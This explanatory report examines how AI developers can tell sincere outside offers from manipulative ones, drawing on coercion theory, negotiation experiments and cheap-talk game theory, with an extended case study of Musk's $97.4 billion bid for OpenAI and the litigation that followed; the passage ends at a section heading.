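# How AI developers should respond to outside offers that may be meant to manipulate them

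## What makes an offer manipulative, and what replies are open to a developer?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems receive proposals from outsiders whose motives they can't see. For example, a rival may suggest that both companies slow down, an investor may seek a controlling stake, or a government may offer a contract. Some of these outsiders want the deal they describe, but others want something it doesn't mention, such as time to catch up or a look at the developer's plans. There is no dedicated research literature on how a developer should respond when it can't tell which kind of outsider it faces. The useful ideas come from philosophical work on coercion and manipulation, experiments on negotiation, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Hardly any of that work is about AI companies, so it may not apply where a developer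 differs from the bankers and students in the original examples.

In September 2026 the heads of several competing developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, said publicly that AI development needs to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of these companies could in theory slow its own work at any time, but that competition and profit discourage this, so the proposals depend on the rivals acting together. In a hypothetical case, one developer writes privately to another and proposes that both delay their next large training run for six months. The same letter, word for word, could come from a company that is frightened of the technology or from one that has fallen behind and plans to keep training in a data centre that nobody else can inspect.

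The first letter is a sincere offer, whose maker wants the stated deal and intends to keep it. The second is a sham offer, whose maker either wants some other effect or plans to break the deal.

### Offers, threats and hard bargaining

A developer has to know that a proposal is an offer before asking whether it is sincere. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shaped the usual test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, threats and offers both have the form "if you do this, I'll do that", and they differ in how they compare with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. The test compares the baseline with the outcome that the recipient likes less. A robber who demands a woman's purse is making a threat, because if she keeps it she gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home. A travel salesman is making an offer, since the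 customer who doesn't pay simply goes without a holiday, as he would have anyway.

A chip supplier that asks for a board seat in return for next year's chips is making an offer, provided the developer had no claim to those chips. The supplier is making a threat if it says it will withhold chips the developer has already paid for. Some proposals both reward acceptance and punish refusal, as when an investor promises a board a billion dollars if it agrees and threatens a baseless lawsuit if it doesn't. Philosophers call these "throffers", and on this test they count as threats.

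The baseline is sometimes unclear. Suppose the supplier has renewed the contract every year and now wants the board seat before it renews again. Refusing would leave the developer worse off than it expected to be, but no worse off than it has a right to be. Nozick considered a hard case in which a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating in return for a service. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but plainly a threat by any moral standard. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard later treatment, asked whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which often depends on rights. Harry Frankfurt objected to using expectations as the baseline. In his example, described in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant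 who raises his prices disappoints his customers but only makes them a poorer offer.

Wertheimer and Frankfurt seem closer to the truth about commercial dealings. A supplier that asks for more than it did last year is bargaining hard. David Zimmerman illustrated an exception with an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. A supplier that had first cut the developer off from every other source of chips would be much like that employer.

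### Manipulation and the two kinds of sham

A manipulator, unlike a robber, often needs the target not to understand what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Radim Belohrad's account, in which the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones, fits sham offers best. It is too narrow as a general definition, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative. Shlomo Cohen concluded in 2025 that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as playing on the target's weaknesses or departing from what people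 expect in the situation.

Anne Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than finding the feature that makes people suspect it. In an outside offer, that feature is usually a hidden aim. A workable definition, then, is that an offer is manipulative to the extent that it works because the developer misjudges what the outsider wants. Ordinary hard bargaining isn't manipulative by this definition. A seller may conceal the lowest price he'd take, but everyone at the table knows that he wants to sell and that sellers do this. An invented deadline is closer to manipulation because it not only adds pressure but also gives the developer a false belief about why it has to hurry.

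Sham offers come in two kinds. In a false promise, the outsider won't do what it says. For example, a rival agrees to pause training but keeps going. In a true offer with a hidden purpose, the outsider might well go through with the deal, but its reason for making the offer lies elsewhere. Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI raised this possibility, since a bidder may really have the money, whatever its motive. A contract with a heavy penalty for breach helps against a false promise but does very little against a hidden purpose, because the outsider can achieve that purpose without breaking its word.

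Negotiation scholars have long allowed that an offer may not be meant to reach agreement. Jeong, in *International Negotiation*, quotes Fred Iklé's 1964 definition, in which parties put forward proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement".

### How an offer does harm

*False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) lists reasons someone might negotiate without wanting an agreement: to stall until circumstances improve, to gather intelligence on a competitor, to extract better terms from a third party, to build a reputation, or to calm outside critics. Looking at these motives from the recipient's side, and adding the harms that follow signing, gives five ways an offer can hurt a developer.

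| Route | How the harm comes about | Does refusing at once prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The developer keeps its side and the outsider doesn't | Yes |
| Disclosure | The developer reveals plans, finances or technical limits during talks | Mostly, though its reasons for refusing may reveal something |
| Delay | Talks tie up managers or hold back a decision until events favour the outsider | Mostly, though a formal bid takes time to answer |
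| Public price or expectation | The announcement sets a figure or a standard to which investors, courts or the press then hold the developer | No |
| Dependence | The developer comes to rely on the outsider's money, chips or data | Yes |

A developer is exposed to a broken promise or to dependence only if it accepts the offer. Dependence can arise without a lie, because the outsider can honour every clause and still gain the ability to make threats it couldn't have made before. Disclosure and delay can happen during talks, so a developer that negotiates for two months and then refuses has already revealed information and lost time. A public offer can set a price or an expectation even if the developer never replies. Sometimes the outsider hopes for a refusal, because a developer that turns down a public call for a pause looks reckless, and the outsider never has to pause.

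Accepting a sincere offer can also lead to legal costs. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an antitrust suit claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The report appeared within days of the executives' public statements. The claim is only an allegation, but a company that is sued has to defend itself even if it never agreed to anything.

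There is experimental evidence on delay in negotiations. Glozman and colleagues put 38 students into 19 pairs, with one student representing a high-tech company and the other a government agency. The company wanted an expansion permit and a grant of up to $400 million. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week. In nine pairs, the researchers privately told the company's negotiator that the agency's official would soon retire and that the successor would offer better terms. That negotiator would score highest by keeping the talks going without agreeing. Two of those nine pairs reached a deal, compared with nine of the ten pairs in which both sides wanted one.

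The stallers used ordinary methods. Four of the nine claimed, for one session, to be representatives with no power to sign, which none of the sincere players did. Stallers also talked about cooperation more than twice as often as sincere players (5.4 remarks per negotiation against 2.2). Their partners did not notice the stalling. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how far the other side wanted no agreement at all, partners of stallers gave an average of 2.2 and partners of sincere players 2.0. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and a board with lawyers and investigators might do better than students typing to each other. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that it will notice when someone is wasting its time.

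### Four replies

A developer can engage, negotiating on the outsider's terms with a view to accepting, without first demanding proof. It can refuse. It can reply conditionally, committing itself only if the outsider does something specified first or at the same time, for example, "we'll hold back our run from the day an auditor we both accept confirms that yours has stopped". Or it can verify before answering, checking facts about the outsider or its conduct by means that the outsider doesn't control.

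Engaging with the offer leaves every route to manipulation open. Refusing closes most of them, but it loses the deal if the rival was sincere. A conditional reply protects well against a broken promise, but it tells the rival what the developer would settle for. Verification takes time, which helps an outsider who wants delay. In practice, a developer will often combine these replies, for example by checking a bidder's finances while stating the conditions on which it would talk.

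### When to accept

In game theory, an outsider's type is whatever it privately is or knows, such as being sincere or being a sham. The developer's prior is the probability it gives to the outsider being sincere before it examines the offer. As evidence comes in, the developer should use Bayes' rule to update the odds of sincere to sham, multiplying them by how many times likelier the evidence is from a sincere outsider than from a sham one.

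The stalling experiment supplies numbers to practise on. Among the sincere company negotiators for whom the researchers could code this, 89% made their first concrete proposal without being asked. Among the stallers, 33% did. Start from even odds. A counterpart who volunteers a proposal is 8/3 times likelier to be sincere than before, in terms of odds, which makes the probability of sincerity 8/11, or about 73%. A counterpart who waits for a request drops to 1/7, about 14%. (The percentages come from 18 students, so they illustrate the arithmetic and shouldn't guide a real negotiation.)

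But if stallers learned that developers were watching for this clue, they would volunteer a proposal in the first minute, since doing so takes almost no effort, and the clue would become useless. This is why game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its policy while the other's stays the same, and the developer's beliefs match how each type of outsider really behaves. In equilibrium, a clue remains useful only if sham outsiders can't copy it or don't find it worthwhile to do so.

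Given some probability of sincerity, how high must it be? The simplest answer comes from the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, who treated placing trust as placing a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the offer is sincere, *G* the gain from a sincere deal and *L* the loss from a sham. Refusing brings zero. Accepting brings *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth more than refusing when

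*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 200, the threshold is 200/300, or two thirds. At a probability of 60% the developer loses 20 on average by accepting, and at 70% it gains 10.

One of Coleman's examples shows how demanding the rule can be. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon and needed £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. The bank's manager arranged the money in minutes, with no contract. The bank could lose exactly £200,000, while its possible gain, future business from the shipowner, was vague. If that business was worth £20,000 (an invented figure), the manager had to be more than about 91% sure of the shipowner. Coleman's account also explains when information is worth gathering. The person deciding wants to move *p* well away from the critical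 point, in either direction. Evidence that could not move *p* across that point would not change the decision.

A manipulator can try to distort the developer's estimate of *p*, the most obvious target in the formula, or of *G* or *L*. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes network marketing recruiters who told stories that presented the drawback of drawing in friends and family as a benefit. Recruits who accepted the story could apply Coleman's rule correctly and still join. A developer can be misled in the same way if it takes its estimate of the gain from the outsider's own presentation.

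A fourth target is the payoff from refusing, which is zero for a pure offer. Under a threat, or when a refusal will look bad in public, refusing causes the developer a loss *R*. Accepting then beats refusing when *p* > (*L* − *R*)/(*G* + *L*). With *R* = 50, the threshold in the example falls from two thirds to one half. An outsider that can't make itself look more honest can get the same result by making refusal more harmful to the developer. Harm that occurs whatever the developer replies, such as harm from a price already in the newspapers, doesn't affect the comparison.

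Coleman's rule assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk, which is doubtful where the loss could sink the company. It allows only yes or no, although the developer could check the offer first. It also treats the offer as the only one the two parties will ever discuss, although an outsider that expects to come back next year has more reason to behave well. Finally, it takes *p* as fixed, when *p* depends partly on how the developer is known to respond. Suppose 70 of 100 offers are sincere. With the same gain and loss as before, accepting them all earns an average of 10 per offer. If the developer becomes known for accepting offers and this attracts 20 more sham ones, the sincere share falls to 70 in 120, or 58%, and the same policy loses an average of 25 per offer.

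## How did OpenAI answer Musk's $97.4 billion bid?

Elon Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI is a useful case because the two sides have argued about it in court ever since, and much of the argument is public. OpenAI refused the bid within five days but still had to spend money dealing with it.

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he started a competing company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), and in 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the original charitable purpose. By then a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled a for-profit business whose investors could earn only up to a fixed cap. As OpenAI (2025) explained in a later court filing, the board was considering turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would exchange its economic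 interest in the old business for shares in the new one. Someone would have to decide how many shares it should get, so a public estimate of what the nonprofit owned was likely to matter.

### The bid and the refusal

On 10 February Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent the board a letter of intent proposing to pay $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI, Baron Capital, Valor Management, several other investment firms and some investors whom Toberoff didn't name.

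Altman replied "no thank you" on X the same day and offered to buy Musk's platform, which he called by its old name, Twitter, for $9.74 billion. On 12 February Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped the conversion to a for-profit company. They argued that otherwise the charity should receive what an independent buyer would pay. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported.

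Someone who mainly wants to own a company doesn't usually offer to withdraw for nothing, so Musk's promise to do so fits better with wanting to stop the restructuring. He might have wanted that to protect a charity he had helped to fund, or to hold back a competitor. Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks* reports that OpenAI had to finish reorganising by the end of 2025 or risk losing as much as $10 billion of private funding, so a halt would have served either aim.

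In effect, Musk's lawyers told OpenAI to stop the conversion or put up with the bid. By Wertheimer's test, this wasn't a threat if the bid was lawful, because a company has no right to be free of unwelcome bids. OpenAI later argued that the bid was unlawful.

### Why OpenAI called it a sham

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. The table below lists OpenAI's allegations on the left and explanations that a sincere bidder might give on the right.

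| What OpenAI alleged | Could OpenAI know it on 10 February? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The letter included no evidence of financing | Yes | Buyers often arrange the money after a first approach |
| The bidders had done no due diligence (inspection of the business) | Yes | Outsiders can't inspect a private company without its permission |
| The *Wall Street Journal* had the letter before the board did | Yes | Publicity makes it harder for a hostile board to ignore a bid |
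| The bid came during a fundraising and a restructuring | Yes | A bid after the restructuring would have come too late |
| Many of the backers were close associates of Musk | Yes | Investors tend to back people they know |
| One named backer had committed only $5 million | No, he revealed it later on television | Other backers may have committed far more |
| The same backer said the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI | No, he said it in the same interview | Genuine buyers also want to see inside a company |

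The lack of due diligence is weak evidence of a sham bid by itself, because a sincere bidder couldn't have done any either. OpenAI had a better point about the price. The bidders said they based it on OpenAI's historical results and its "projections", but OpenAI says it had never published projections or given them to any of the named investors. Unless the bidders were using leaked figures, they didn't have the projections they claimed to have used.

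The backer in the last two rows is Ron Baron, a longtime investor in Musk's companies. His $5 million was less than 1/19,000 of the price. OpenAI alleges that he also admitted doing very little work on the bid and described its purpose as "discovery", the legal term for making an opponent hand over evidence. This is the closest the counterclaims come to direct testimony about a hidden purpose. However, someone who did so little work on the bid isn't a very good witness to why other people made it. OpenAI's lawyers were also summarising a television interview in the way that suited their client.

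OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks that Musk likes. That may be true, but a bid can be serious even if its price is a joke. In 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, which many people took as a joke about cannabis, and he bought the company at that price.

Suppose that each of the five facts available on 10 February is twice as likely to come from a sham bidder as from a sincere one, and that the odds of a sham start out even. If the facts were independent, together they would raise those odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But they aren't independent, because a sincere bidder who expected a hostile board and had to act before a restructuring might well hurry, go to the press, turn to friends for money and leave the financing for later. If the five facts always occurred together, they would count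 only once, and the probability of a sham would be 67%. The actual probability is presumably somewhere in between.

Musk's earlier conduct may have been better evidence of his motives than any of this. OpenAI alleges that in March 2023, days after quietly incorporating xAI, he supported a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI says this would have stalled its work while its competitors caught up. A few weeks later, Musk's lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, presenting Musk as a worried former donor and director and not mentioning xAI. When OpenAI asked for the customary restrictions on their use, the lawyer allegedly warned that it would "regret this conversation". If that account is right, Musk had already made one request to OpenAI with a hidden purpose. The moratorium is weaker evidence, since Musk had been warning about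 the dangers of AI for years before he incorporated xAI.

If OpenAI recognised the bid as a feint, as it says it did, then the bid wasn't manipulative in the sense of working because the developer misjudges what the outsider wants. In its unfair-competition claim, OpenAI instead accuses Musk of deceiving the public about his intention to buy. That fits most of the alleged harm, since investors might hesitate, and regulators might take the price seriously, whatever the directors believed.

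### The bidders' case

Toberoff maintained that the bid was serious and that OpenAI would have known this if it had examined the offer closely. He told Reuters it was "telling" that OpenAI regarded having to pay fair market value as interference with its plans, Engadget reported. The underlying argument is roughly that OpenAI's leaders were about to move valuable assets from a charity to a company owned partly by investors and employees, and that the insiders deciding what the charity received had reasons to keep the figure low. An outside bid provides a price that they didn't choose. After the rejection, Toberoff complained that OpenAI was selling the assets to itself for a fraction of what Musk had offered.

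Two witnesses supported parts of this account when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026. According to AIChief, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, said the bid would create a market price that the attorney general had to consider. The judge then questioned him without the jury present, and he said he couldn't remember discussing the bid with Musk. She decided to strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, Swift (2026) reported.

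In testimony about Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Musk explained the bid by saying, "They were trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them," Courthouse News reported. He knew why he had made the bid, but he also had an obvious interest in describing it that way. Even if he wanted to stop them, that doesn't show how much he wanted to own OpenAI.

Musk had also texted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to ask whether he wanted to take part. Malay Mail (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, Zuckerberg did not join. Seeking such a rich partner is some evidence that Musk wanted the bid to be able to succeed, because a purely symbolic bid doesn't need so much money. But Meta competes with OpenAI, so the approach would also make sense as part of an effort to hold OpenAI back.

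### What the directors owed the bidders, and the charity

The bidders said that the board had a duty to consider their proposal in good faith. This is generally right, although directors owe the duty to the corporation, not to the bidders. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, so its directors owe it a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached the duty of care by approving a sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with very little information about its value. Directors can also be careless in refusing an offer. In practice, Delaware courts give a board a lot of discretion to refuse if its members have no personal stake and have informed themselves.

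Directors who have a duty to consider an offer don't have to accept the highest one, especially if they run a charity. When the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). But a charity has no shareholders to enrich, and the same court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. So if OpenAI's directors honestly believed that Musk would damage the mission, they could turn down $97.4 billion or even a much higher offer.

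The main issue is whether the restructuring was itself a kind of sale. OpenAI denied that it was converting the nonprofit, which it said would continue to exist and would swap one economic interest for another. The bidders argued that control was leaving the charity, and that the only open question was who would get it and for how much. Taylor's statement that OpenAI was not for sale fully answers an outside buyer. It doesn't address the worry that the charity would get too little from the insiders, which would be reasonable even if Musk had never intended to pay.

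### What the bid cost OpenAI

In its counterclaims, OpenAI described several costs that it bore even though it had refused:

- The directors met to discuss the letter and to plan for the possibility that Musk would escalate. Senior employees took time from other work to brief them.
- The board commissioned legal and financial analyses of the bid's terms.
- The nonprofit's assets now had a price that OpenAI hadn't chosen, just as it was preparing to value them. Musk's lawyer also announced that the bidders were ready to match or exceed any higher bid.
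- Investors had a new reason to hesitate. Part of the worry was that Musk might end up in charge, since after he bought Twitter he dismissed about 80% of its staff.

OpenAI put no dollar figure on these harms and left the damages for a trial to determine. It claimed only that the bid "may ultimately" raise its cost of capital. The adviser fees and lost time are plausible, but they were probably small for a company of this size.

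It seems doubtful that the bid harmed OpenAI's fundraising. On 31 March 2025, nine days before filing its counterclaims, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. The bid may have made that money slower or more expensive to raise, but it didn't drive investors away.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, more than Musk had offered. It's unclear whether his bid raised that figure, because investors' estimates of the whole company had risen a great deal in the meantime. If it did, the charity gained at the expense of OpenAI's other shareholders, and it seems odd to count that simply as damage.

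OpenAI would have faced most of these costs whatever it replied, and the directors had to review the bid whether or not they thought it was genuine. A bidder with enough money to be plausible can therefore make a board review its offer just by sending a letter. Negotiating would have added to the costs, since the bidders would have asked to see the company's finances.

### What the court has and hasn't decided

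Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring while his lawsuit continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard argument on the request six days before the bid. On 4 March 2025, she denied it, expedited the trial of his core claims and paused the rest of the case. Law360 reported that she called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed.

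Musk then asked the court to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), his lawyers relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people who petition the government, and on California's litigation privilege, which protects communications made as part of a lawsuit.

On 12 August 2025, the court denied the plaintiffs' motion to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, according to The American Bazaar, which quoted the order. The judge reasoned that Musk's dealings with the media about the bid were too far removed from courtroom advocacy for the litigation privilege to cover them (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). Both the unfair-competition claim and the interference claim survived. The interference claim concerned Musk's decision to share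 the letter publicly (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025).

This ruling means that a fake takeover bid, publicised to damage a competitor, could be unlawful in California. The judge did not decide whether Musk made one. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal wrong, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence. Later that month, a magistrate judge told OpenAI that it would have to wait for further evidence about the bid and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

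The trial that began in April 2026 was mainly about Musk's accusations. He had dropped his fraud claims shortly beforehand (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The bid came up almost by accident. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to evidence about the bid, and that the judge paused the trial to sort out the consequences.

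On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it has even less to do with whether Musk's bid was sincere.

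Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that on 26 May his lawyers were preparing for that appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims. The counterclaims appear to be still undecided. No outlet seems to have reported a ruling on them, or the filing of an appeal, between 26 May and early October 2026.

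### Would a request for proof of funds have worked better?

When Altman posted his refusal, he knew who the bidders were, what was missing from the letter and how Musk had behaved before. He had reason to be suspicious but couldn't be sure, because he didn't have Baron's interview, the promise to withdraw or any of the trial testimony.

However, OpenAI didn't need to know whether the bid was sincere. If the directors thought that even a fully paid sale to Musk would harm the mission, the gain in Coleman's rule was zero or negative, and accepting couldn't have been justified, however likely the bid was to be sincere. Proof of funds couldn't have changed the decision, though it might still have affected investors, regulators, and the directors' own view of what the charity's assets were worth.

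Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how financing can change a board's response to a bid. He made his offer on 14 April 2022 without committed financing, and the board adopted a takeover defence the next day. About a week after the offer, he disclosed commitments of $46.5 billion, and by 25 April the board had agreed to sell. Taylor chaired Twitter's board at the time, so in 2025 he had good reason to know that an odd-looking bid from Musk could have money behind it. He also knew that committed financing did not guarantee a smooth sale, because Musk tried to back out in July 2022 and completed the purchase only after Twitter sued him.

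One reason to ask the bidders for financing details is that their response would have helped show whether the bid was sincere. Sincere bidders often leave these details out of a first letter, so their absence means little, but far fewer would ignore a direct request. If the bidders hadn't answered, OpenAI would have had a much better reason to call the bid a sham, and the $97.4 billion figure would have been somewhat less credible as a benchmark. A request would also have shown that the board was considering the bid. Altman's joke suggested that the answer was already decided, and Musk was suing Altman at the time.

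There are objections to asking the bidders for proof of funds. The request could have made the board look open to selling, which OpenAI was denying, and it would have kept the story in the news while OpenAI was raising money. The bidders might also have produced the money, since Musk was one of the richest people in the world, and that would have made the price harder to dismiss. Proof of funds is good evidence that a bidder can pay, but it reveals little about the bidder's purpose, since a rival who wants to disrupt a restructuring may also have the money.

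Asking for details would probably have served OpenAI slightly better than refusing instantly. The request should have come from Taylor, not Altman, and could have been very short: "The board will consider the letter. Please name every investor and send signed commitments for the full price by 13 February. We won't share confidential information in the meantime, and this request doesn't mean that the assets are for sale." The board could then have voted on 14 February, as it did. If the commitments had arrived, the directors could still have refused because of the mission. They would have had a more awkward price to explain, but directors of a charity ought to know about such a price before they decide what the charity should receive.

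## What do an outsider's words, and the offer itself, reveal?

Musk's lawyer said that the bid for OpenAI was serious. A lawyer for a bidder who only wanted to disrupt OpenAI would have said the same, so his statement didn't help distinguish a serious bid from a disruptive one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them, they bind nobody, and nobody can check them.

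Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival proposing a six-month pause is sincere. With the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 200, it should accept only if that chance is above two thirds. The rival then adds, "You have our word that we'll stop." A sincere rival and a sham one are equally likely to write this, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 60%.

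Insincere outsiders can copy a promise, a warm tone or a paragraph about shared values as easily as people who are stalling can volunteer a proposal.

If sincere outsiders readily promise to keep a deal, the developer has reason to worry about an outsider that avoids doing so. But the outsider's lawyers may have told it to promise nothing, which is quite likely when competitors discuss slowing down together.

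### When talk does inform

Talk is informative when different kinds of speaker want different responses. The economists Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that has to give her a demanding or an undemanding job. Neither gets anything from a mismatch, so Sally has no reason to lie. Similarly, if two developers are planning to test each other's models and one says its staff know more about cyberattacks than about biology, the other can usually believe it.

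At the opposite extreme, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) explains why messages can't be informative in any equilibrium of such a game. The recipient would use the information to gain at the sender's expense, so the sender would be better off saying something uninformative.

Most outsiders fall somewhere between these cases, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what they can credibly report. Suppose a security firm has inspected a developer's data centres and knows how much protection they need, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows only that every level is equally likely, and it wants its spending to match the need. The firm also wants spending to follow the need, but because it sells protection, its preferred level is always higher than the need by an amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss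 grows with the square of the distance between actual spending and its preferred level.

Let *b* be 0.1. If the developer believed exact figures, a firm that had found a need of 0.5 would report 0.6. The developer would learn to subtract 0.1, the firm would respond by adding 0.2, and so on. But the firm can credibly say "low" or "high". Let *x* be the level that divides the two. On hearing "low", the developer knows that the need is between 0 and *x*, and it spends the average, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it spends (1 + *x*)/2. A firm that has found a need of exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise firms on one side of the line would want to switch. Its favourite level is *x* + *b*, so this has to lie halfway between the developer's two responses:

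*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3. The developer spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A firm exactly at the cut would like spending of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. With a larger bias the cut moves down, and once *b* reaches 1/4 it arrives at zero. The firm would then say "high" whatever it had found, and the developer would learn nothing. (A bias below 1/12 allows three or more levels, so reports can become finer as interests get closer.)

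Even a crude one-word report can help the developer. Without any report, the developer would spend 0.5, with an average squared error of about 0.083. A credible report of "low" or "high" reduces that error by 63% when the bias is 0.1, but by only 27% when the bias is 0.2.

The developer also learns more from "low" than from "high", because "low" narrows the need to a range of 0.3 and "high" only to a range of 0.7. The firm loses sales by saying "low", so it says so only when the need is small. In general, a developer can give more weight to what an outsider says against the outsider's own interest. A patient deceiver could exploit this by conceding small points early to mislead the developer about a bigger one.

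Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch during the internet bubble, is a real example of a biased sender. The bank rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and wanted business from the companies he rated. According to the regulators' complaint that Crawford quotes, Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. An investor who knew this could have read a 3 as a warning, while one who took the scale literally would have thought it was neutral.

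A serious limitation of the model here is that the developer must know the sender's bias. It can estimate how much a security firm would like to oversell, but it doesn't know the motive of a rival that proposes a pause. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the recipient ignores them, so similar interests make useful talk possible but don't guarantee it.

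### Talk before bargaining

Buyers usually have a reason to sound less interested than they are, since enthusiasm raises the price. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, analysed a game in which both sides can say whether they are keen before they name prices, and found that these statements can still be informative. Saying "keen" weakens a buyer's position on price but makes the seller more likely to continue the talks. A buyer with a lot to gain cares more about continuing the talks than one with little to gain, so it is more willing to weaken its position on price by saying it is keen.

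This only works on an outsider that cares about the price. A rival that opens talks to delay the developer or to see its plans never expects to pay, so it can sound as keen as it likes.

### Lying about intentions

So far the outsider has been reporting a fact, but when a rival proposes a pause, the developer also needs to know what the rival will do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies lies about intentions, using the Allies' deception before D-Day as its example. The Allies could invade at Calais or Normandy, and would have gained more from a successful invasion at Calais. They placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

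If both sides had reasoned perfectly, the Germans would have ignored the fake army, and building it would have been pointless. Crawford's explanation is that some people follow rules of thumb instead. The simplest recipient believes what he hears. A more sophisticated one expects a lie and does the opposite, and the next expects the sender to have anticipated that. Crawford also includes fully sophisticated players, who know how common each rule is.

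When sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender tells the lie that fools the most common kind of recipient. Even a sophisticated recipient that understands the trick can lose to it, because it also has to guard against the many simpler senders, and the best defence against them may leave it open to the sophisticated one. When sophisticated players are common, the game goes as it would have without any messages.

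Disbelieving everything isn't safe either. Crawford's lecture describes an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao has to choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires on Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao decides that the fires are a bluff, takes that road and runs into the ambush. A developer that always did the opposite of what a rival seemed to want would be just as easy to steer as one that believed every word. If what an outsider says is uninformative, the developer should decide as if the outsider hadn't said it.

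### How often do people tell the truth when lying would pay?

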